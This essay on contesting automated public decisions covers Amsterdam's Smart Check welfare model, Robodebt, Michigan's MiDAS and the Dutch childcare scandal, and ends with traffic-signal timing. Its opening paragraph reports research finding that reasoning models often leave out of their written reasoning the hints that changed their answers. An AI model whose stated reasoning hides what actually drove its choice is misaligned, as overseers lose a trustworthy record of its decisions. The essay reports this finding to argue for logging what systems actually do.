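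Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured the problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models are nearly two years old, and exam questions differ from benefit claims. Still, a welfare agency that let such a model pick files could not treat its written reasons as a record of why it picked them. For the software agents that now adjust traffic signals in Beijing, a log of the data they received and the commands they sent would be better evidence than any explanation they write.

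### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam has tested a readable model on real benefit applications. Normally a caseworker reads each application and decides whether an investigator should look into it. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a program, Smart Check, to take over the first screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications they investigated. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

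The city chose an explainable boosting machine over more opaque alternatives, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts. This kind of model gives each factor its own curve. Training goes around the factors many times, adjusting one curve slightly at each turn to correct part of the remaining error. An analyst can then plot the finished curve for, say, the number of addresses and read off how much each extra address adds. To score an applicant, the model looks up one value on every curve and adds them together:

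$$s=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_{15}(x_{15}),\qquad \text{risk}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The second formula turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. (Some versions also add terms for pairs of factors.) In an example with invented values, the baseline $\beta_0$ is −0.6 and an applicant gets +0.5 for having several addresses, +0.6 for an earlier benefit, −0.2 for assets and nothing for the rest. The sum is 0.3 and the risk is 0.57. Smart Check sent applications above 0.56 to an investigator, so it would send this one. If the applicant had a single address, the +0.5 would disappear and the risk would be 0.45. The example shows why the breakdown is exact, as it was for Dana.

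Smart Check used 15 factors. The city's public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, groups Smart Check's data under home address, housing situation, previous social assistance, assets and income. Pulitzer Center describes three of the factors more precisely: whether the applicant had applied for or received benefits before, the applicant's total assets, and the number of addresses on file. The city deliberately left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postal codes because they can stand in for ethnicity. Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam's earlier fraud model used 315 inputs, including language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments.

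An applicant who read the public entry would learn roughly what information the model used, but not its curves or threshold, and so could not calculate a score. Reporters could, because the city gave them several versions of the model and they ran a hypothetical applicant through it. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), its October reply to the audit office, the city's executive accepted that residents should be told personally how algorithms use their data. But for existing systems, it promised only to examine one by one what staff, money and technology would allow.

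#### Testing for bias

Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could have copied any prejudice in them. The city therefore ran the first model on applications from 2021 and 2022, had experts re-examine the applications it flagged, and compared the errors across groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following figures for the first model.

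| Share of people | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The top three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the bottom row suggests bias against Dutch ones, since flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. Lighthouse Reports notes that when groups differ in how many of their applications deserve investigation, closing one of these gaps tends to widen another. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model also treated non-Western nationals almost twice as badly as Western ones.

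To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. In tests, this removed most of the gap between the two groups. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, but the city had not checked for it.

#### The claimants' council

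The people whom Smart Check would score had objected long before these tests. Amsterdam has a Participation Council of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, and city employees first presented the plan to it in the fall of 2021. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" recalled one member, Anke van der Vliet. After two more meetings the council was still unconvinced, though its comments led the city to use fewer factors and to drop age. (Algorithm Audit's committee, by contrast, lists age among the factors an agency may use. People can have this argument only because both lists are public.)

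In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot for the city, thought there was too much emotion in the group for it ever to agree. That may be so, but the objection about proportion does not depend on how the model works, so the city could not have answered it with a curve.

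#### The pilot and its end

The city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check in mid-2023 (accounts of the exact months range from April to August). The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

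Part of the failure has a simple explanation. More than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people, so the model greatly overestimated how many applications deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. The comparison with caseworkers is also less certain than it sounds, because the sources describe it differently. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications, but according to Lighthouse's analysis, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would leave only their earlier record for comparison.

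Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, though the team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the model, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Screening went back to caseworkers, whose judgment can't be plotted as 15 curves the way the model can. The city's own analysis had found caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The public register, last updated in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the city's claim that the model can pick out applications better than staff can.

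Smart Check's readable design helped outsiders examine it, but its curves did not reveal the bias. No factor mentioned nationality, and an applicant with a perfect breakdown of her own score would have seen nothing wrong. The city found the bias by counting its mistakes by group, which it could also have done with an opaque model. The pilot shows that a city can explain every individual decision exactly and still run a system that treats groups unequally, but one pilot cannot show that readable models are less fair or less accurate than others.

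### A charge point that displayed its rules

Electric-car charging offers a test with lower stakes and ordinary users. Alfrink and colleagues studied a full-size cardboard copy of an Amsterdam charge point, with a tablet fixed to the top. The tablet showed invented data, and a researcher advanced the screens with a hidden remote control. The team set up the copy beside real fast chargers in the center of the Netherlands and invited drivers who stopped there to try it. Nine drivers, two women and seven men, did so over two days.

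The tablet listed the rules that governed charging, such as priority for shared cars, and showed each rule's current state and its effect on charging speed. When charging ended, it displayed a receipt with the energy delivered, any rules that had changed during the session, and a code for saving a copy. In terms of Dana's claim, drivers got both the general rule and a breakdown of their own case.

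The project's designers and officials hoped that truthful information would let drivers judge whether the system was fair, and so accept it. Many drivers found the information a burden. "I just want to charge," said one. Another would have liked to know how the system worked, but preferred to read about it afterwards, because someone who plugs in on the way to the shops has no time. The first version gave charging speed in amperes, which meant little to people who wanted to know when the battery would be full. Still, several drivers talked about charging at other hours.

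Drivers also mistook the rules for buttons. They tried to work out which to choose, and some were annoyed to learn that they couldn't choose any. "If I have no influence on it, what should I do with it?" asked one. When asked what they would do if they disagreed with the system, most said they would look for another charge point, and one said they would complain on Twitter. Nobody mentioned using the receipt to object, although the designers had intended it to support a complaint.

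Most drivers did not mind that software was making decisions, but they were bothered by the priority given to shared cars, which none of them drove. One Amsterdam driver connected it with the city's left-leaning politics and feared that private cars would have to wait longer in future. Alfrink and colleagues take this as a sign that operators should concentrate on explaining the choices people dispute. The display's main success was that drivers who thought the policy unfair now knew it existed.

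A study of nine people using a cardboard mock-up cannot show how a whole city would respond. The drivers were mostly well educated, and electric cars were still largely limited to affluent people. They had stopped at a fast charger and had to imagine a slower one in town, where many drivers regard any charge as a bonus. Someone waiting for rent money would probably read an explanation more closely. The study also did not test the obvious remedy, which is to give people some control. Alfrink and colleagues think control might have made the information seem worthwhile, but might also have made people who already felt overwhelmed more anxious.

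### Explanation on its own

Information alone can be enough when residents can fix the problem themselves, as with the letter from Dana's landlord. It can also start an argument, as it did over priority for shared cars. But Dana cannot delete the second address herself, so an official has to correct the record and score the claim again.

The Participation Council got further than most residents do. Its members learned about Smart Check well before the pilot, questioned the people building it and had age removed from the model. They still could not stop the pilot, which ended when an elected official decided he could not defend the results.

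Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions, and that they went on rejecting the technology. Operators often hope for more when they use explanations to win people's trust and a promise of appeal to win over the rest. The recipients may have had little reason to believe in an appeal that was only hypothetical. Dana would want to know who will look at her address and whether they will do it before her rent is due.

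## Contesting a decision about one person

Dana can prove that she has lived in one home all year, but her payment stays on hold until someone at the agency deletes the false address. Contestability is the practical ability to take a challenge to someone with the power to change the decision. *Challenging the Machine*, from the Stanford University research center CISAC, adds that the opportunity to do this should be "tailored to the capacities and circumstances" of the people who need it. A procedure that only a lawyer could follow would be of little use to Dana.

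### What a challenge requires

In 2019 the Australian government proposed contestability as one of eight ethical principles for AI and asked for comments. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analyzed the 65 published responses that touched on contestability. Some respondents saw the ability to contest as a democratic right, valuable in itself. Others saw it as a way to make systems fair or to find out which ones were failing. They also disagreed about whether people should be able to challenge a system's design as well as its output. Most responses came from universities and companies, and Lyons and colleagues warn that they may not reflect the views of the people most exposed to AI decisions.

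Contesting a decision differs from what computer scientists call recourse, in which a person changes something about herself to get a new result. Recourse assumes the decision was right. Dana uses recourse when she gets a letter from her landlord, and she contests the decision when she asks the agency to delete the address.

Despite their disagreements, the respondents described much the same steps. A person learns of a decision, receives an explanation, finds a route to a review and gets a new decision. A challenge can follow all of these steps and still fail, for example because the money has already gone. For Dana, a workable challenge has six conditions:

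- Notice: the agency tells her that it has made a decision, that software played a part in it, and how to object.
- Usable reasons: she learns which facts the agency relied on, in enough detail to spot the false address.
- Time and help: she has long enough to find her tenancy agreement, and free advice if she needs it.
- No irreversible harm in the meantime: the agency does not leave her without rent money, or take money from her, while the dispute is open.
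- A reviewer with authority: someone other than the original decision-maker can look at all the evidence and change the outcome.
- Correction for others: if the address check turns out to be faulty, the agency repairs it and reopens the other claims it affected.

The law can spell out these conditions more or less precisely. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) want the United States to give people an individual right to contest AI decisions, alongside regulation of whole systems. They sort versions of this right into four archetypes along two axes. One axis runs from rules, which fix the details in advance ("reply within 30 days"), to standards, which someone interprets later ("reply within a reasonable time"). The other runs from rights that guarantee only a procedure to rights that also settle what counts as a wrong decision.

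American law on disputed credit card charges defines a billing error and gives the customer 60 days to report one and the card company at most 90 days to resolve it. Until then, the customer can withhold the disputed amount, and the company may not try to collect it. Precise rules like these are easy for ordinary people to use and easy to enforce, but they can miss unforeseen problems. Agencies make routine benefit decisions in large numbers, and claimants mostly challenge them without a lawyer, so fixed deadlines and an automatic pause during a dispute seem the better starting point for these decisions.

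### Decisions that nobody can change

Dan Davies, a writer and former banking regulator, calls an arrangement in which nobody can change the decision an "accountability sink." Interviewed in Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he describes it as a mechanism that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner." Working Library's *Unaccountability machine* gives the example of a hotel where an executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. When a guest arrives to find that the room is not ready, the clerk can offer a voucher but not a room. The guest cannot reach the executive, who may never hear about the problem. The same page quotes Davies's rule that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it.

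Davies set out to write a book about how terrible all this was, but after about a year he concluded that a modern economy cannot run on individuals who each answer personally for every choice. A judge who applies the written law instead of her own preferences also hands responsibility to a system, and most people would want her to. Claimants likewise benefit when a caseworker can't bend the eligibility rules for a friend. The arrangement does harm when it prevents anyone who could change a rule from learning what happens to the people affected by it. Dana's caseworker therefore doesn't need the power to overrule the software, as long as Dana can easily reach someone who has it.

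Software makes it easy to accidentally set up a process in which no one is accountable for a decision. The caseworker blames the score, the developer says the software does what the contract specified, and the policy official believes that caseworkers make the final decision, and all three may be telling the truth.

### The argument from error

The practical case for letting people contest decisions rests on three premises:

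1. Claimants know relevant facts that the system lacks.
2. They can supply those facts only if the operator tells them what it has assumed.
3. Correcting a mistake early costs less than correcting it late.

If all three hold, even an operator that cares only about accuracy and money has a reason to make its decisions contestable.

The first premise is well supported for benefits. Australian tax records show what an employer paid someone over a year, but not in which weeks that person earned it. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher writing for Austaxpolicy, examined official data on benefit recipients who had some income between 2010 and 2019. Fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments, and only 5 to 10 percent of those on parenting payments, had a stable income through the year. For nearly all the others, the annual total didn't show when they had earned the money, which they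 knew. This is a reason to ask claimants, but not to accept whatever they answer, since they can forget or lie.

The second premise needs a qualification. People can often tell that a result is wrong without an explanation, because their payment has stopped or a debt is absurdly large, but they need one to know which evidence would correct it. Dana could send the agency a year of payslips and change nothing, because the mistake concerns her address.

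The third premise is the least certain, because notices and reviewers cost money on every decision, but only the wrong decisions yield a saving. Roughly, contestability pays for itself when

$$c < e \times p \times s$$

where $c$ is its cost per decision, $e$ the share of decisions that are wrong, $p$ the chance that the claimant catches the mistake, and $s$ the amount saved by correcting it early. If 5 percent of decisions are wrong, claimants catch one mistake in five, and each early correction saves $4,000, the operator can spend up to $40 per decision. If only one decision in a thousand is wrong, the figure falls to 80 cents.

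This calculation leaves out what the operator can learn from one case about others. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, an article on the Stanford project, notes that challenging a single decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. If Dana's complaint leads the agency to a fault in 300 other files, her review pays for itself many times over, but the agency will find those files only if it looks for them.

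### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme tested all three premises on several hundred thousand people. Before 2015, when tax records and benefit records disagreed, a compliance officer at the Department of Human Services examined the file and could ask the employer for details. Robodebt removed most of that work. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the commission's description of the new process. The department's software compared what employers had reported to the tax office with what the person had declared. If the figures differed, the person had to go online and explain why. If the person did not reply or did not explain the gap, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the period and calculated a debt from the result.

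Suppose Ravi earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lost his job, and then spent 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. He reported everything correctly and owes nothing. His income for the year was A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when he was unemployed. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$300, his debt comes to

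$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 300) = \text{A\$}4{,}550$$

The department could add a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the total to A$5,005.

Another man might earn A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claim benefit for the second half and tell the department that he was earning nothing. His annual income would also be A$26,000, but he really would owe A$4,550. The department could not distinguish him from Ravi by annual income alone. It needed the fortnightly figures, and Ravi had already provided his.

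In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the federal judge who approved the latest compensation, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, against about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,070 each. The government collected about A$751 million of this. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the law professor Carney (2026) gives almost the same total but counts 794,000 debts and 526,000 people, presumably because the two counts include different groups. There is no single error rate for the scheme, but the royal commission found, based on the department's own pilot, that 60 percent of the planned interventions would raise debts that were probably inaccurate.

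#### A right to reply that few could use

People could formally contest these debts from the start, but the department gave them an income figure and a period that might be wrong, and left them to disprove it. The records they needed could be five years old, and nobody had told them to keep any. Officials told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, that averaging was the best available evidence and that they used it only when people had not taken the chance to provide information. But according to a whistleblower inside the department, staff were not allowed to check the results against evidence people had already sent in.

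People still receiving benefits had 28 days to agree to a repayment plan before the department began taking money out of their payments. It could also seize tax refunds, send in debt collectors and ban debtors from leaving the country. American law would have prohibited a credit card company from treating a disputed restaurant bill this way.

Carney describes two rounds of internal review that people had to complete before they could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reheard government decisions from scratch. The department also avoided issuing the formal decision people needed to reach the tribunal, and delayed when they pressed for one. Without one, they could only keep arguing with the department or give up.

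#### Rulings that changed one case at a time

Those who did reach the tribunal usually won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the royal commission's count of 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate, and 114 in which it accepted the averaging. Carney, then a member of the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that the method was unlawful, and did so four more times that year. The scheme continued until November 2019.

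The tribunal had full authority over each debt but could not rule on the scheme itself. It held first-level hearings in private and did not publish those rulings. If the department had appealed, the next ruling would have been public, but it did not appeal and continued averaging everyone else's income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the royal commission's finding that neither of the two departments involved had any system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions.

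The manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the key 2017 ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read robodebt ruling* (2023) reports her evidence that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. The staff had other work, but that is only about 33 decisions per person per year, which suggests that the volume was less of a problem than the fact that reading them was nobody's job. In Davies's terms, the feedback link between the tribunal and the people who ran the scheme was broken.

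Outside pressure ended the scheme. By early 2017, a campaign called #NotMyDebt and negative press reports had made it notorious, but it continued after the Ombudsman's investigation that year, in which officials concealed critical legal advice. Then Deanna Amato brought a test case to the Federal Court. She had worked full-time for half a tax year and studied on a student benefit for the other half, almost exactly Ravi's situation. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

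#### The cost of late correction

The government refunded what it had collected and paid a further A$112 million under a settlement in 2021. After the royal commission published documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, the two sides negotiated again. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of this as compensation, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Most can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. People who developed a psychiatric illness because someone close to them died can also claim, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, says the fixed payments should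 be finished by March 2027 and individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

Together the two settlements come to as much as A$660.5 million on top of the refunds, or about A$830 for each of the 794,000 debts Carney reports. The department could have spent that much checking every debt before sending it and been no worse off. This is hindsight, and few systems are wrong as often as Robodebt was, but a phone call to the employer would have cost only a fraction of the A$830.

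### Childcare, unemployment and home care

Four other cases make it less likely that Robodebt was the work of unusually careless officials in one country. All four are famous failures, though, and a system in which appeals worked would not have become famous.

| System | People affected | Scale of the error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit | More than 40,000 parents recognized as victims by 2025 | Repayment of a full year's benefit, sometimes over a small fault | At least €30,000 for each recognized parent |
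| Michigan's MiDAS | About 40,000 people falsely accused of fraud | 93 percent of 22,427 fully automated findings wrong | About $21 million in refunds, and a $20 million settlement agreed in 2022 |
| Arkansas home care | Thousands of disabled and older people | Software that mishandled cerebral palsy in hundreds of cases | A court struck down the formula in 2018 |
| Idaho disability budgets | About 4,000 adults | A formula built after officials discarded most of their records as unusable | A 2016 ruling, then a settlement that required a new formula |

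Michigan's case is the closest to Robodebt. From October 2013, the state's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to look for fraud. The program spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly over the weeks, so it attributed "undeclared" income to weeks when people had been out of work. It then posted a questionnaire to the person's online benefits account, which many had stopped checking after they found a job. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could by default be found to have committed fraud. The agency demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

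In Michigan, notice was the first safeguard to fail, and the others were of little use to people who did not know they had been accused of fraud. Legal clinics and lawyers saw the pattern as clients came in with similar stories. A federal lawsuit and the state auditor added pressure, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015. The 93 percent error rate comes from the agency's own later review.

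The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013, a machine-learning risk model helped choose which claims staff examined, and it used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as an input. When staff found a fault, such as a missing document or a small unpaid share of the childcare bill, they often reclaimed the entire year's benefit. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Parents who asked what they had done wrong struggled to get an answer, and some who requested their files received pages of blacked-out text.

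These parents did have a reviewer with authority, the Council of State, which is the highest court for such disputes. It could have ruled that reclaiming everything was disproportionate, but it upheld the practice until October 2019. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for families whose payments had stopped, helped bring the affair to light, as did members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned in January 2021. Carney, drawing on research into similar failures in several countries, lists complicated redress procedures and a lack of legal aid among the causes.

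In Arkansas and Idaho, software decided how much care people received. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgment to set the weekly hours of home help a disabled person could have under Medicaid, the US public health program for people with low incomes. The state then adopted a formula that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. One woman with cerebral palsy dropped from 56 hours a week to 32, though her condition had not improved. The nurse who assessed her could only tell her that the computer had decided. Legal aid lawyers sued, and their case revealed that the formula mishandled cerebral palsy. According to Bellovin's *Contestability*, the Arkansas Supreme Court found in 2017 that the state had not given proper notice of the new method.

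Idaho used a formula to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When some of the budgets fell sharply, the state refused to explain how it had calculated them, saying the formula was a trade secret. A federal judge ordered it to disclose the formula. Experts working for the recipients then found that officials had built it from a small and unreliable set of past cases, and in 2016 the judge ruled that the state's method violated the recipients' right to due process. Nobody outside the state could have discovered the problem from one person's budget letter. In both states, court orders protected some recipients' care while the cases went on, a protection the Australian and Dutch claimants did not get. This mattered because a later refund cannot replace help someone needed at the time, such as being lifted out of bed.

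### Simple rules can do the same damage

Little of this software was hard to understand. Robodebt needed only division, and MiDAS followed hand-written logic. Officials had derived Idaho's formula from past records, but it would fit in a spreadsheet. The Dutch risk model was harder to read, but a human policy of reclaiming everything ruined the parents. A critic can therefore argue that the opacity of AI models did not cause these scandals, and that banning neural networks would have prevented none of them.

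That is correct, and it counts against treating interpretable models as a sufficient safeguard, but it does not show that legibility was irrelevant. A claimant needs to find out what the operator has assumed about her, and a simple calculation kept secret is as inaccessible to her as a neural network. Spain's BOSCO, which checks who qualifies for an electricity discount, is another fairly simple program, and the government would not release its code.

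Because these systems were simple, their faults were easier to find once somebody gained access. Carney could tell from individual files that averaging had no basis in law, and the experts in Idaho could trace the formula back to its bad data. If a learned model had estimated each person's fortnightly earnings, there would probably have been no common mistake for a tribunal member to point to. Proving the model unreliable would have required testing it on thousands of cases, which a claimant cannot do.

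The critic could argue that further explanation would have done little after March 2018. By then, Carney writes, every interested Australian knew that crude automation lay behind the debts, even though the government kept the detailed workings secret. The scheme still ran for another 20 months. The government already had the rulings it needed, but no rule obliged it to apply them to anyone other than the person who had appealed.

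### Most people never appeal

Individual rights help only those who use them. Carney calculates that about one Robodebt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. The royal commission's 545 rulings imply a somewhat higher rate, still well under one in a thousand. Carney could make this estimate only because the court case established how many debts were wrong, a figure missing for most benefit systems.

A benefit system that works does better, though most people still do not appeal. For Britain's Personal Independence Payment, which supports people with long-term illnesses or disabilities, human assessors award points using a published table. By the British government's figures, claimants appealed roughly 8 percent of initial decisions in the benefit's first decade, and tribunals overturned about 4 percent of all decisions. Claimants won about two in three of the cases that reached a hearing in 2024.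 In Australia, the Ombudsman reported 9,068 tribunal applications about Services Australia's decisions in the eleven months to May 2024. Most were free to lodge, and half took longer than 16 weeks to resolve.

People with strong cases are more likely to appeal and to persist, so the British success rate does not mean that two-thirds of all decisions are wrong. Some claimants accept a correct decision, but others are too ill, too busy or too frightened to fight a wrong one, so a low appeal rate does not show that the remaining decisions are right. Carney points to how much effort internal review takes, for which the Australian agency allows itself 49 days and sometimes takes much longer.

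Even a few appeals can reveal a large fault. Robodebt's averaging was wrong in principle, so one well-reasoned ruling in March 2017 was enough for the department to recognize the problem. Smaller faults are harder to detect through appeals. Suppose a mistake affects 1,000 of an agency's 100,000 decisions. If 8 percent of the people affected appeal, 80 cases will reach a tribunal, scattered among thousands of others. If one in 2,000 appeals, probably none will. The agency would also have to recognize that the 80 cases were related. Nobody had labeled the Robodebt cases at the tribunal, so to produce the royal commission's figures, staff had to search the debt files by hand for suspiciously steady earnings.

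So the objection is right that appeals cannot be the main way to find errors. A forum run by the consultancy KPMG, one of the respondents in Lyons and colleagues' study, argued that the burden of contesting should not rest "solely with victims." An agency can have people recheck a random sample of its decisions, which also catches mistakes about those who would never complain. When it loses an appeal, it can search its records for everyone in the same position and correct their cases without waiting to be asked. Kaminski and Urban's proposal already assumes that regulators will also examine whole systems. Appeals are still necessary because an auditor who checks a sample of files sees only what is in them. In Dana's file, for example, the auditor would find two addresses.

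The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain in plain language how they automate decisions, give people a clear path to review, and let independent experts inspect the rules. It also recommended that agencies stop collecting a debt while someone is disputing it, unless they have express legal authority to continue, and that the tribunal publish rulings that matter beyond a single case. Carney reports that Australia has since replaced the tribunal with one whose leaders can refer a systemic problem to the department responsible and to an oversight council, and that the department then has three months to report what it has done.

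An early test concerned another way of assigning earnings to fortnights, which the old tribunal had rejected in August 2024. The new tribunal referred the problem that December, but the oversight council declined to hold an inquiry. Carney credits officials with suspending recovery of the affected debts reasonably promptly. According to the Ombudsman's report, the Department of Social Services then announced that it would review the debts under its own interpretation of the law instead of the tribunal's. The response was faster than in Robodebt, and the disagreement is public, but the tribunal still can't make the department apply a ruling to everyone else.

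Reviewers' time is limited, so it also matters which steps people can appeal. Carney would not allow individual appeals against software that only selects cases for investigation, because a human investigator also has to choose whom to look at first. Carney would instead have regulators check the software for bias. This is reasonable when being selected does the person no harm. But a flag from Amsterdam's Smart Check could lead to a home visit, and Dana's payment stopped for three weeks. Her agency could remove most of the harm by paying her while it investigates. She would then need an appeal only if the agency refused her claim, though she should still be able to have the false address deleted before her next application.

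## Contesting settings that affect everyone

Unlike Dana, a driver who waits longer because the city changed a signal plan has no letter addressed to her and no record that someone could correct. The city made no decision about the driver in particular, so she has nothing to appeal, and she may not know that anything changed.

### Losses too small to appeal

Suppose that every day a new signal plan delays 3,000 drivers leaving a side street by 12 seconds each and saves 10,000 drivers on the main road 6 seconds each. The side-street drivers lose 10 hours a day in total and the main-road drivers gain almost 17, so the plan looks like an improvement. A side-street commuter who makes the trip 250 days a year loses 50 minutes, which is less time than a complaint would take her. But if she passes six such junctions on her way to work, she and her neighbors each lose five hours a year, a total that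 would not appear in any single signal plan.

The same is largely true of a routing change that sends a few hundred extra cars a day down a residential street. The order in which areas lose power during cuts is even harder to contest, because it affects nobody until the operator uses it, and by then it is too late to object.

Giving Dana notice, usable reasons and a reviewer with authority could solve her problem, because correcting her record affected nobody else. Even a sympathetic reviewer could help the commuter only by changing the setting, which would also affect drivers who preferred the old one.

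The economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s why large groups rarely organize when each member has only a small stake. Each member gains little from a campaign and gets the benefit whether or not they helped. A supermarket at a junction has more to lose from a bad traffic signal plan than any one driver does, and it probably knows which city official to contact.

### Objecting as a group

Collective contestation is when a group of residents, or someone acting for them, challenges a system setting before a body that can change it for everyone. Residents need to know what they are objecting to, so the operator has to publish the system's goals and weights, such as a rule that counts delay per vehicle and gives pedestrians no weight. Before launch, an impact assessment estimates who will gain and who will lose, ideally street by street. The assessment that the EU's AI Act requires of public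 bodies does not cover road traffic or electricity. At a hearing, residents can dispute the estimate or argue for different weights. A trial period gives the setting an end date, and the operator must present measured results before the setting can continue.

Few residents have the time or training to contest these settings themselves, so some governments pay experts to do it for them. American electricity and gas companies need a state commission's approval for their prices and many of their programs, and publicly funded advocates can argue against the companies there. In August 2022, Minnesota's commission stopped four gas companies from passing on to customers $58.6 million of the costs they had run up in February 2021. Each household's share was too small to justify hiring an economist to recover it. According to *Attorney General Ellison helps save utility customers nearly $60M* (Minnesota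 Attorney General's Office, 2022), the attorney general, a state department and the Citizens Utility Board had all argued for customers, and regulators rarely refuse such costs.

Traffic signals have no equivalent of a utility commission. A city's engineers set the timings, usually following guidance from their profession, and a resident who thinks the guidance is wrong has to persuade the profession to change it.

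### Three seconds of yellow

Mats Järlström, who had studied electrical engineering in Sweden, took an interest in yellow lights after a red-light camera in Beaverton, Oregon, caught his wife making a turn. He looked up how the city had chosen the length of the yellow and found a formula:

$$y = t + \frac{v}{2a + 2gG}$$

Here $y$ is the length of the yellow in seconds, $t$ the driver's reaction time, $v$ the speed of the approaching car and $a$ the rate at which it can comfortably brake. The last part adjusts for hills: $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 feet per second squared, and $G$ is the slope of the road, positive uphill and negative downhill. For a car at 44 feet per second (30 miles an hour), a one-second reaction, braking at 10 feet per second squared and a level road, the yellow lasts

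$$y = 1 + \frac{44}{20} = 3.2 \text{ seconds}$$

The formula protects a driver who is too close to stop. In the second before she reacts, her car covers 44 feet. Braking takes another $v^2/2a$, or 96.8 feet. A driver more than 140.8 feet from the stop line can therefore stop comfortably, but a closer driver has to keep going. At a steady 44 feet per second, a car 140.8 feet away takes 3.2 seconds to reach the line, so it arrives just as the light turns red.

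Drivers slow down before they turn. Suppose a driver is just under 140.8 feet from the line when the light turns yellow, too close to stop, and must slow to 22 feet per second to turn safely. She travels 44 feet before reacting. Over the next 2.2 seconds she brakes from 44 to 22 feet per second and covers 72.6 feet. The light then turns red while she is still about 24 feet from the line. She crosses it 1.1 seconds later, in front of the camera, although she reacted on time and drove sensibly.

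Järlström's correction follows the same driver through each stage. If $v_e$ is the speed at which she enters the junction, the yellow should last

$$y = t + \frac{v - v_e}{a + gG} + \frac{v_e}{2a + 2gG}$$

The middle term is the time she spends slowing down, and the last is the time she needs to cover the remaining distance at her lower speed. In the example, the three terms add up to 1 + 2.2 + 1.1, or 4.3 seconds. For a car that goes straight through, $v_e$ equals $v$, so the middle term is zero and the formula reduces to the old one.

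#### From a ticket to a new standard

Järlström wrote to officials and spoke to the press about his findings. Oregon's engineering board fined him $500 for publicly criticizing the timing of traffic lights without an engineering license, according to the Institute for Justice's *Oregon Engineer Makes History With New Traffic Light Timing Formula* (2020). The institute, a public-interest law firm, represented him when he sued. The board refunded the fine, and in December 2018 a federal judge ruled that Järlström could discuss traffic lights in public and call himself an engineer while he did so.

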